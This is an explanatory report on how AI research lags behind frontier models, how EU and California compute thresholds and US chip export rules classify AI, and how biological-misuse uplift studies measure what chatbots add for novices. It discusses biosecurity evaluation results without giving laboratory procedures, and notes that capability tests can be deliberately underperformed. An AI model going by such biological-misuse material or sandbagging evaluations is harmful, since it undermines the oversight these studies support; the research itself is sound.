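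The name "ChatGPT" causes a similar problem. The audit counted the main model as GPT-3.5 Turbo in the 1,897 papers that called it only "ChatGPT". The full text of 189 of these papers named the actual OpenAI model, which was closer to the best available than GPT-3.5 Turbo was in 119 cases and further away in none. Excluding every paper with an unspecified "ChatGPT" lowers the median gap to 7.49. Assuming instead that these papers all used the best model ChatGPT then offered lowers it to 2.21, but that assumption is probably too generous, since many would have used the free version.

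### How small losses multiply

Gringras and Salahshoor use a simple calculation to show why undisclosed settings matter. Suppose nine settings, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning time, are each slightly worse than they could be, so that each lets the model show 95% of its ability. Together they leave

0.95⁹ = 0.63

or 63%. A model that could complete 80% of a set of tasks would complete about 50%. If each setting preserved only 90%, the nine together would leave 39%.

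This assumes that the losses are independent, so that each setting removes the same fraction whatever the others are. Real settings interact; for example, extra reasoning time can partly make up for a poor prompt, which makes the combined loss smaller. In another diagram in the audit, each setting is a ceiling, so only the lowest one limits the model. On that assumption, nine settings at 95% give 95% overall.

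The audit also gives a more dramatic example, in which nine downgrades cut a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps were measured directly, and all three also replace the model with an older one. The example illustrates how losses could add up, but it does not estimate how much a typical paper understates AI capability.

### Two other audits

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) measured the age of the models tested in 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, but the newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were 455 to 722 days old. Thirty-five studies included a model family that already had a public successor. Iacono picked the studies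 by hand, with help from GPT-5.6, to cover a wide range of subjects, so the figures apply only to those 40.

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) analysed 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed. The average age of the newest model named in a study rose from 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in spring 2026. The early 2023 figure could hardly have been much higher, because ChatGPT was only a few months old. If researchers had not switched to newer models, the average would have reached almost 33 months.

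Randomised trials, usually the most trusted evidence in medicine, tested some of the oldest models. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested one from a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other study designs. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag because of which models researchers choose, not because trials are slow.

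That conclusion is too strong because the comparison covers only studies of current model families, which leaves out the trials that delay affected most. A trial that started with the newest model and took two years could easily be testing a discontinued one by the end. The comparison also includes only 22 trials. Half of the trials didn't identify the version they used, so some that mention only "ChatGPT" may have tested a newer model than the audit assumes.

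### What a newer model would change

Gringras and Salahshoor state the main reservation themselves: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They didn't repeat any of the experiments, so they can't say which conclusions a better model would overturn. They did test whether papers with negative conclusions had used models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, and found no clear difference. This test would not detect cases where an old model made a positive result too modest.

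Iacono suggests that claims age at different rates. Statements about what AI can or can't do, and rankings of models, go out of date fastest. OpenAI reported 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5. The two figures come from different set-ups, but a paper that tested GPT-4o and concluded that AI fails at most of the benchmark's software repairs would still soon have been wrong. Findings about how people trust or use AI may last longer. The Oxford study belongs partly in this group, since the wrong advice came mostly from how people asked their questions, according to Axios. Even that could change if a newer model were better at asking for missing details.

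Researchers have re-run a few evaluations, and the results suggest that a study's general finding can hold even after its exact figures go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports an experiment, run three times over 13 months, in which models decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Founders from elite universities received more money in every run, from old and new models alike, but the size of the advantage changed. The only model still available under its original name after a year showed about four-fifths of its earlier bias. Such changes matter in practice because New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of their hiring software for up to a year.

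Replacing the judge can change a result as much as replacing the model being tested. *CARE-MH* (2026) re-ran tests of mental-health chatbots with the original models and GPT-4o as the judge, and the scores were nearly identical to the old ones. Newer chatbots produced quite different scores, but newer judges also gave lower marks to the same answers. A study that updated both at once therefore couldn't show whether the chatbots had changed.

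Results can differ even when the model stays the same. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 first got 7 of 11 legal questions right and then, in a repeat with full records, all 11. Nobody can tell what went wrong in the first run because its code wasn't saved. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that single runs are an unreliable basis for judging any model. Its tests date from March to June 2025, and it doesn't claim that newer models are as unstable as the four it tested. Its advice to repeat tests is still sensible, but only new tests can show how much repetition a current model needs.

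Sometimes a study cannot be repeated. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that its researchers tried to query every model in the study again and found that they could no longer run the study as specified. The model in second place in one of its rankings was no longer available to them or to reviewers.

### Reporting standards

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers the model, the settings, any human comparison, the number of runs and whether the conclusions match the evidence. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits any of three items:

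- the exact version of the model
- whether the claim concerns the best available AI or a particular class of model, with a tested model that fits the claim
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option

This would take about two sentences. The date of the tests is on the full list but not among these three, while a separate specification of the same checklist bases rejection on the version and the date. The authors have not yet resolved this difference.

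The date should be one of the essential items. Its absence is the main reason the audit's headline figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 points. Facchini's results also show that a model's name may not be enough to identify how it behaved a year earlier. Authors omit the date more often than the version. An earlier check of 159 medical papers in leading journals, cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, found that 97% gave the version and 51% gave the date.

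Iacono proposes adding a short note when a journal accepts a paper, listing the models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect. For important claims, he also proposes that authors re-test a few cases that could change the result. Only three of the 40 studies he reviewed had clearly updated their evidence with a newer model, but such updates can be quick. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested six models in August 2026 and added five newer ones in September, reporting the two groups separately.

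His simplest proposal, which requires no new tests, is for authors to write "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" instead of "large language models achieve 68%."

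## Laws that classify models and chips by training compute

Researchers can repeat an outdated study with a newer model, but a threshold in a law applies until somebody amends it. The European Union and California both use thresholds for training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Training compute is counted in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California's is ten times higher.

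Lawmakers wanted to identify the most capable models. Training compute is an input rather than a measure of capability, but it was a good proxy as long as developers improved their models mainly by making them bigger and training them on more text.

### Why regulators count operations

For an ordinary language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer this formula to developers who need to estimate their totals. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion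 training tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

operations, which is 10% below the EU line.

Developers choose the number of parameters and the amount of training data before training starts, so a regulator can ask for the total training compute in advance. The European Commission expects developers to estimate it before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Benchmark scores come later because testers need a finished model. But the estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, so a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could be slightly over the threshold.

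Compute has other practical advantages. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that compute is easy to quantify and detect, that suppliers can withhold it, and that few companies make the chips. Compute is also expensive enough that the 10²⁵-operation threshold initially affected only a handful of companies. The European Commission put the cost of reaching it at tens of millions of euros.

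Training compute was also linked to capability. Each new GPT model used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and each was clearly better. But even supporters of compute thresholds knew that compute was a crude proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because it only roughly indicates a model's capabilities, which in turn only roughly indicate how dangerous the model is.

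### The rules in late 2026

| Rule | Line | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ operations, if the model generates language or turns text into images or video | Documentation and a copyright policy |
| EU, model with systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations | Safety evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| EU, model modified by another company | A third of the original model's training compute | The modifier takes on a developer's duties for its changes |
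| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Published safety plans and incident reports |

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but kept the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold, as the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows. Crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which are the Act's target. The developer may argue otherwise, but it bears the burden of proof and must follow the rules in the meantime. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

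The European Commission can also designate a model below the training-compute threshold as posing systemic risk. It has said that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive, although it describes its thinking about agents as preliminary.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or ask them to withdraw a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

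California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, classifies AI models by the total compute used to train them. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A 2023 federal order also used training compute, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the US government has revoked it.

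### What counts towards the total

A reasoning model gets part of its ability from training after the main run. Typically the model attempts many problems, and the developer trains it further on the attempts that succeed. Before reasoning models appeared, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended counting only the main run, because scaling laws described that part and developers would not have to recalculate after every round of fine-tuning. California and the EU chose to count later training too, which suits reasoning models better.

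Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model attempts a billion mathematics and coding problems, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, and its developer trains it on the best tenth of the attempts. Generating text takes about 2 × P operations per token, so the attempts take 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on the best tenth takes another 6 × 10²³. Under the Commission's guidelines, the discarded attempts count too, so the total rises from 9 × 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²⁵, and the model crosses the EU threshold.

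If a different company does the same extra training, however, it doesn't take on a developer's duties, even though it has made an identical model. The extra training amounts to at most 29% of the original compute, which is below the threshold of a third. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The computation used to answer customers' questions counts towards neither total. A 1,000-token answer from this model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a 100,000-token answer takes about 100 times as many, or 2 × 10¹⁶. The true ratio is somewhat higher because each token takes slightly more computation as the text gets longer. A customer can therefore buy far more reasoning from the same model without changing its legal category.

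Adding inference compute to the training total would hardly help. The original training used as much compute as 450 million of the long answers, so a customer who had the model attempt one problem 1,000 times would use only 0.0002% as much. All customers together may use more than training did, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of four to one, but one customer's answers don't improve another's. A rule for inference would need its own limit, perhaps on the compute a developer lets a customer use for one task.

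*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the EU's regime, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary approach, none of which has such a rule. SB 53's definition also covers only training and modifications.

### How far the proxy has weakened

Extra computation at inference can raise a model's score substantially. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. o3 scored 75.7% within the normal budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much inference compute, though its training compute was the same in both cases.

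*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that developers or users could use more inference compute to raise a model below a threshold to the level of those above it. It adds that this has limits because many techniques reach a plateau, so a model of GPT-4's ability given 100,000 times as much inference compute might be unable to use most of it. Ansari suggests, as a possibility rather than a measured result, that a task which needs a model trained with 10²⁶ operations to answer in one pass may need only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer.

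Training after the main run has had a larger and better-documented effect. Until reasoning models arrived, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for the main run as for later training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new techniques for later training let developers cut the main run's compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, the cost of the main run falls from $200 million to $20 million, while later training still costs $2 million.

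If that is right, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁵ operations can do about as much as an older kind of model trained with nearly 10²⁶. The EU threshold would then be almost ten times more lenient in effect, though no one has changed it. The tenfold figure is rough, and Epoch AI notes that it varies by benchmark.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks, including coding and search. If it had continued the earlier trend in training compute, it would have used about 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Over the same period, the compute for the largest training runs grew fivefold each year. The largest models were often not the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, was larger than most of its rivals but didn't clearly outperform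 them.

This may be temporary. At the time, developers were increasing the compute used for later training about tenfold every four months. At that rate, later training that started at 1% of the main run's compute would match it in eight months. After that, a developer who wanted much more of either kind of training would have to increase total compute, so the total should again be a better indicator of capability. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

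Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also weakens the proxy, because the new model gains abilities that depend partly on the computation used to train the other. The Commission requires developers to count the computation used to generate private training data, but not the computation used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters, trained with 10²⁶ operations, generates a trillion tokens of examples for a model with 30 billion parameters. Generating them takes 8 × 10²³ operations, and training the smaller model on 10 trillion tokens in all takes 1.8 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's official total is 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of the EU threshold, and excludes the 10²⁶ operations used to train the larger model.

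A practical reason for the exclusion is that a company that distils a rival's model usually doesn't know how much compute the rival used. New York's legislature nevertheless tried to cover models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The governor signed the act that December after negotiating changes based on California's law.

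### Models on the wrong side of the line

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Those 37 billion are the ones that matter for the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, V3 took

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) = 3.3 × 10²⁴

operations, a third of the EU line. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 added about 5% to the cost.

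DeepSeek also distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by training it on 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce. The table compares both models with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using Epoch AI's estimate of Claude's training compute and DeepSeek's own test results. AIME is an American mathematics contest for school students.

| Model | Training compute | EU line | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
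|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Above | 16.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Below | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | About 3.5 × 10²⁴ | Below | 72.6% | 62.1% |

R1 beat Claude on both the science and mathematics tests with about a tenth of the training compute. The distilled Qwen model was slightly behind Claude on science but far ahead on mathematics. No one could have predicted the mathematics results, from AIME, from the models' training compute. However, these tests suit reasoning models, and Claude did slightly better than R1 at repairing real software, scoring 50.8% against 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

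The Qwen model also shows how little the one-third rule measures. Even if each of the 800,000 examples was 10,000 tokens long and DeepSeek trained on them three times, the extra training would have taken about 5 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.13% of the original training compute. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model with extensive reinforcement learning, it reached only 47.0% on AIME. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from R1, which the rule doesn't count.

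Whether the EU misclassified R1 is less clear. The Act defines systemic-risk models by capability, so a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can still legally qualify. CSIS's *DeepSeek* predicted that R1's status would be one of the AI Office's first important decisions. But the duties began to apply only in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and by then R1 was no longer clearly among the most advanced models. R1 is good evidence that ranking models by training compute can give the wrong order, but weaker evidence that the law failed to cover a model it should have.

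R1 exposes a gap in the notification procedure. Under the guidelines, until the Commission adds other criteria, a developer has to notify it only if a model crosses the compute threshold or is a sufficiently large modification of a model already classified as advanced. A developer whose small model matches the best ones has the same safety duties but doesn't have to notify the Commission, which would have to notice the model itself.

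It is easier to find models that exceed the threshold but aren't among the most advanced. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 from 2023 among the models known to exceed 10²⁵ operations. A company that started offering GPT-4 in Europe today would have to persuade the Commission that GPT-4 isn't one of the most advanced models, although the best models now score more than twice as high on GPQA. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold. They can't all be among the most advanced. If recent trends continued, about 100 to 300 released models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

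The compute threshold would have caught old or mediocre models even if reasoning models had never been developed. Which models count as the most advanced changes as the best models improve, but the threshold stays fixed, and cheaper chips let more companies cross it every year. Framework lag is therefore a better explanation for why the threshold misses some small models than for why it catches old or mediocre ones.

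### Whether to keep the thresholds

Supporters of thresholds mostly defend them as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them one of the best available ways to find models that deserve further scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports this use but says regulators shouldn't rely on compute to decide whether a company may do something risky. Ansari, who wants rules for inference, still considers training thresholds a useful preliminary check.

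Some mistakes by a compute filter are acceptable if later steps correct them. In the EU, developers can contest a false alarm, and the Commission can designate a model that the filter missed. The filter still catches most of the models that worry regulators. GPT-4's training compute was above the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of the leading models of the next two and a half years, which used up to three times as much, would have been above it too.

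California's higher threshold is more likely to miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model that could reason at length, took 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, slightly less than its weaker predecessor. The plausible range is 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶, so it was probably below California's threshold even though it was one of the best models of early 2025. Claude Opus 4 was probably above it, at 1.5 × 10²⁶, but Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. The law reduces the problem by regulating developers rather than individual models. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a single model above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore hardly avoid the law by releasing a few smaller models, though a company that trained only efficient models below the threshold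 could.

Capability tests come closer than training compute to measuring what lawmakers want to know, but the results depend on how well testers draw out a model's abilities, and a developer who wants a low score can get one by testing badly. It is harder to hide thousands of chips running for months. Compute is still the better way to decide which developers to question first, provided that regulators test models below the compute threshold.

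So far the EU has changed how it counts training compute more readily than it has changed the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to doing so. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and may recommend changes.

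Raising the EU's training-compute threshold would reduce false alarms but increase the number of capable models that go unflagged. At 10²⁶ operations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would probably fall below the threshold, and DeepSeek-R1 would fall even further below it. People who call the threshold outdated may therefore disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests using two training-compute thresholds, one at 10²⁶ operations for any model and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from extra inference. This would cover R1 and the distilled Qwen model. But a reasoning model with only 10 billion parameters would cross the lower threshold after 17 trillion tokens of training, and developers now train most leading models to reason, so a regulator would get a very long list of models. The lower threshold would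 work only if crossing it triggered a light requirement, such as a short standard test, and the full set of duties applied only to models that did well on the test.

### Chips designed around the export rules

American export controls apply a similar idea to hardware. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, based mainly on how fast the chips calculate. It scores each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

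Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip but had slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on these chips. In October 2023 the department dropped the connection test and added a limit on performance density, which is performance divided by the chip's area. Chips scoring between 2,400 and 4,800 could now need permission too, depending on their performance density.

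Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. That is 15% of the H100's score, so a company training a model on H20s would need almost seven times as many chips to do the same arithmetic in the same time.

When a model answers a question, the chip has to read all of the model's active parameters from memory to produce each token, and for a single user this takes much longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, enough for about 57 tokens per second, while the H100 reads 3,350, enough for about 48. The H20 therefore answers a single user faster, even though it does arithmetic more slowly. The H100 is faster when serving several dozen users at once, because it can read the parameters once for all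 of them and the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

Counting arithmetic operations also understates how quickly the capacity to run AI is growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

In April 2025 the US government responded to the gap in the rules by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection speed. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. By August the government had agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue.

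A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its published criteria measured what a chip can do for inference better because they included memory speed. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. It has nearly seven times the H20's computing power and faster memory.

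## Misuse tests designed around chatbots

Compute thresholds identify powerful models regardless of how people might use them. Developers and governments also test models for particular kinds of misuse, mainly help with biological weapons and hacking. Every such test depends on a threat model, an explicit account of who or what could cause harm, how, and which capabilities that would require.

The first tests, in 2023 and 2024, assumed that someone wants to do harm but doesn't know how. This person types questions into a chatbot, reads the answers and does everything else without it. Much of the relevant knowledge is already online, so testers asked how much the chatbot adds to a web search. They call this difference uplift:

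uplift = success with a chatbot and the internet − success with the internet alone

Measuring the difference a chatbot makes is sensible, because one that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger. But testers can't let anyone attempt a real attack, so they first used the quality of written plans and answers as a proxy for success.

### Two early studies of written work

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe an exercise that the policy institute RAND ran with models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. They had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan. Eight specialists then scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), half of them for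 its biology and half for its practical side. The two scores gave a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is weak in either biology or operations. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, so its viability score was 2.37, lower than the ordinary average of the two scores, 2.88.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. RAND concluded that the chatbots of the time could not help with planning such an attack.

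With only 12 teams, however, the exercise could have missed a fairly large effect. The published scores give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1.25 to +0.80 points, so chatbots might have made the plans noticeably better or worse. Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. An extra team of chatbot specialists got the highest score, 5.24, but judging by its logs, this was mostly because it read scientific papers carefully. One of the two chatbots also refused to answer many questions, so the exercise partly measured its safeguards instead of its knowledge.

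OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with more people and shorter tasks. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered written questions. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The markers didn't know who had used GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher for the experts with GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for the students with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI called the effect mild at most.

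The experts seem to have gained more, but they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of expertise from the benefit of a model that doesn't refuse. For security reasons, OpenAI switched off tools such as web browsing and data analysis and limited sessions to five hours. These precautions were reasonable, but they made the GPT-4 being tested closer to a pure chatbot than the version already available to the public.

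Both studies said that they tested only information and planning, not laboratory work. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the studies' limitations were too serious for the findings to be conclusive. That was fair, given how wide RAND's confidence interval was. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) was also fair in saying that the available evidence showed no meaningful increase in risk. It added that getting information is only one step between a bad intention and an outbreak, and that nobody had good evidence about the other steps.

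*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) presents a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons. It accepts that equipment and materials may be the real obstacle, but argues that these are becoming easier to obtain and that some kinds of knowledge help people get round the other obstacles. This is a good reason to test knowledge, though it doesn't establish how much danger a high score represents.

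### Whether a model can teach laboratory skills

Many sceptics based their argument on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. If laboratory work depends on such skills, even perfect instructions from a chatbot can't make a beginner a competent biologist.

RAND published a challenge to this view less than two years after its own reassuring exercise. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that many safety assessments underestimate the danger because they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to the summary in *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they start from the definition, under which knowledge is no longer tacit once somebody has put it into words. They then break laboratory know-how into separate abilities, such as choosing between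 methods or working out what went wrong, and argue that a model can describe many of them.

As evidence, Brent and McKelvey cite the case of a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself demanding chemistry, largely from online sources. They also cite conversations in which three models from 2024 gave guidance on recovering a live virus that they judged accurate.

Neither piece of evidence shows how many people could do the same. The terrorist succeeded, but his case doesn't show how many others tried and failed. He also worked with chemicals, not living cells, although Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than work with cells. The conversations show that a model can write good instructions. The sceptics never denied this, but they doubted that a beginner could follow them.

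Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biological risk organisation SecureBio, make the disagreement more precise in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a teacher or weeks without one, while diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest forms of misuse need mainly the basic skills, so inexperience offers little protection against them. The need for expert judgment remains a barrier only to misuse that requires it. An experiment can measure how far beginners get in a couple of months.

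### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Brent and McKelvey posted the first version of their paper on 12 June 2025. Two weeks later, the non-profit Active Site began the largest experiment of this kind so far. Earlier hands-on studies had involved at most ten people or had been brief.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked in a real laboratory four hours a day for eight weeks, on tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them protocols or taught them techniques.

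Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known, and the results surprised most of them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Share expected to complete the core tasks (median) | Internet only | Internet and AI |
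|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters, including biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They overestimated how well beginners would do even without AI, perhaps because the tasks had become routine for them. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

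This is the best evidence the sceptics have. The participants with AI had strong models, no safety filters and two months, but they didn't finish more often than those without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some skills are easier to show than to describe. Over the weeks, the group with AI lost confidence in its usefulness, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

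But too few people succeeded for the trial to show whether AI helped. The 95% confidence interval includes everything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Some of the partial results favour AI. When asked to keep human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. An analysis of all the tasks together puts AI's benefit at about 1.4 times (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62), but the team designed it after the trial because so few people had finished.

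The cell-growing task provides another reason to doubt the sceptics. The planners had expected it to be difficult because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet.

### Bad advice from the models

A second look at the same trial suggests that the models, and not only the participants' laboratory technique, caused some of the failures. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer before assembling them in the laboratory. By Hong and colleagues' count, 56 people in the AI group requested the correct pieces, but only 12 of them completed the task, so most of them seem to have failed in the laboratory.

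In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made their last attempt with both the right pieces and a suitable method. The success rate at the bench was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given incorrect advice.

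If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Those 25 would still have had to complete the other two core tasks. Even so, the effect is large for a step that involves no manual skill.

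Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable for beginners, but it is based on the quality of the models' advice, and advice that looked good on paper had already misled most of the forecasters.

AI helps beginners much more with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and programming. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the beginners using them, so the beginners were not making full use of the models' abilities.

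The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found something similar in two years of testing, which it described in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. These successes are hard to interpret without a comparison group, because beginners in the Active Site trial managed some tasks without AI.

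A beginner's written work improved by a factor of four or five, while the best estimate for laboratory work is a factor of about 1.4. The two early studies used written work as their proxy, which would have greatly exaggerated the practical benefit of 2025 models to a beginner.

### When the model does the work

In all these studies, the model advises, and a person decides what to ask and carries out every step. Agents can do some of the steps themselves.

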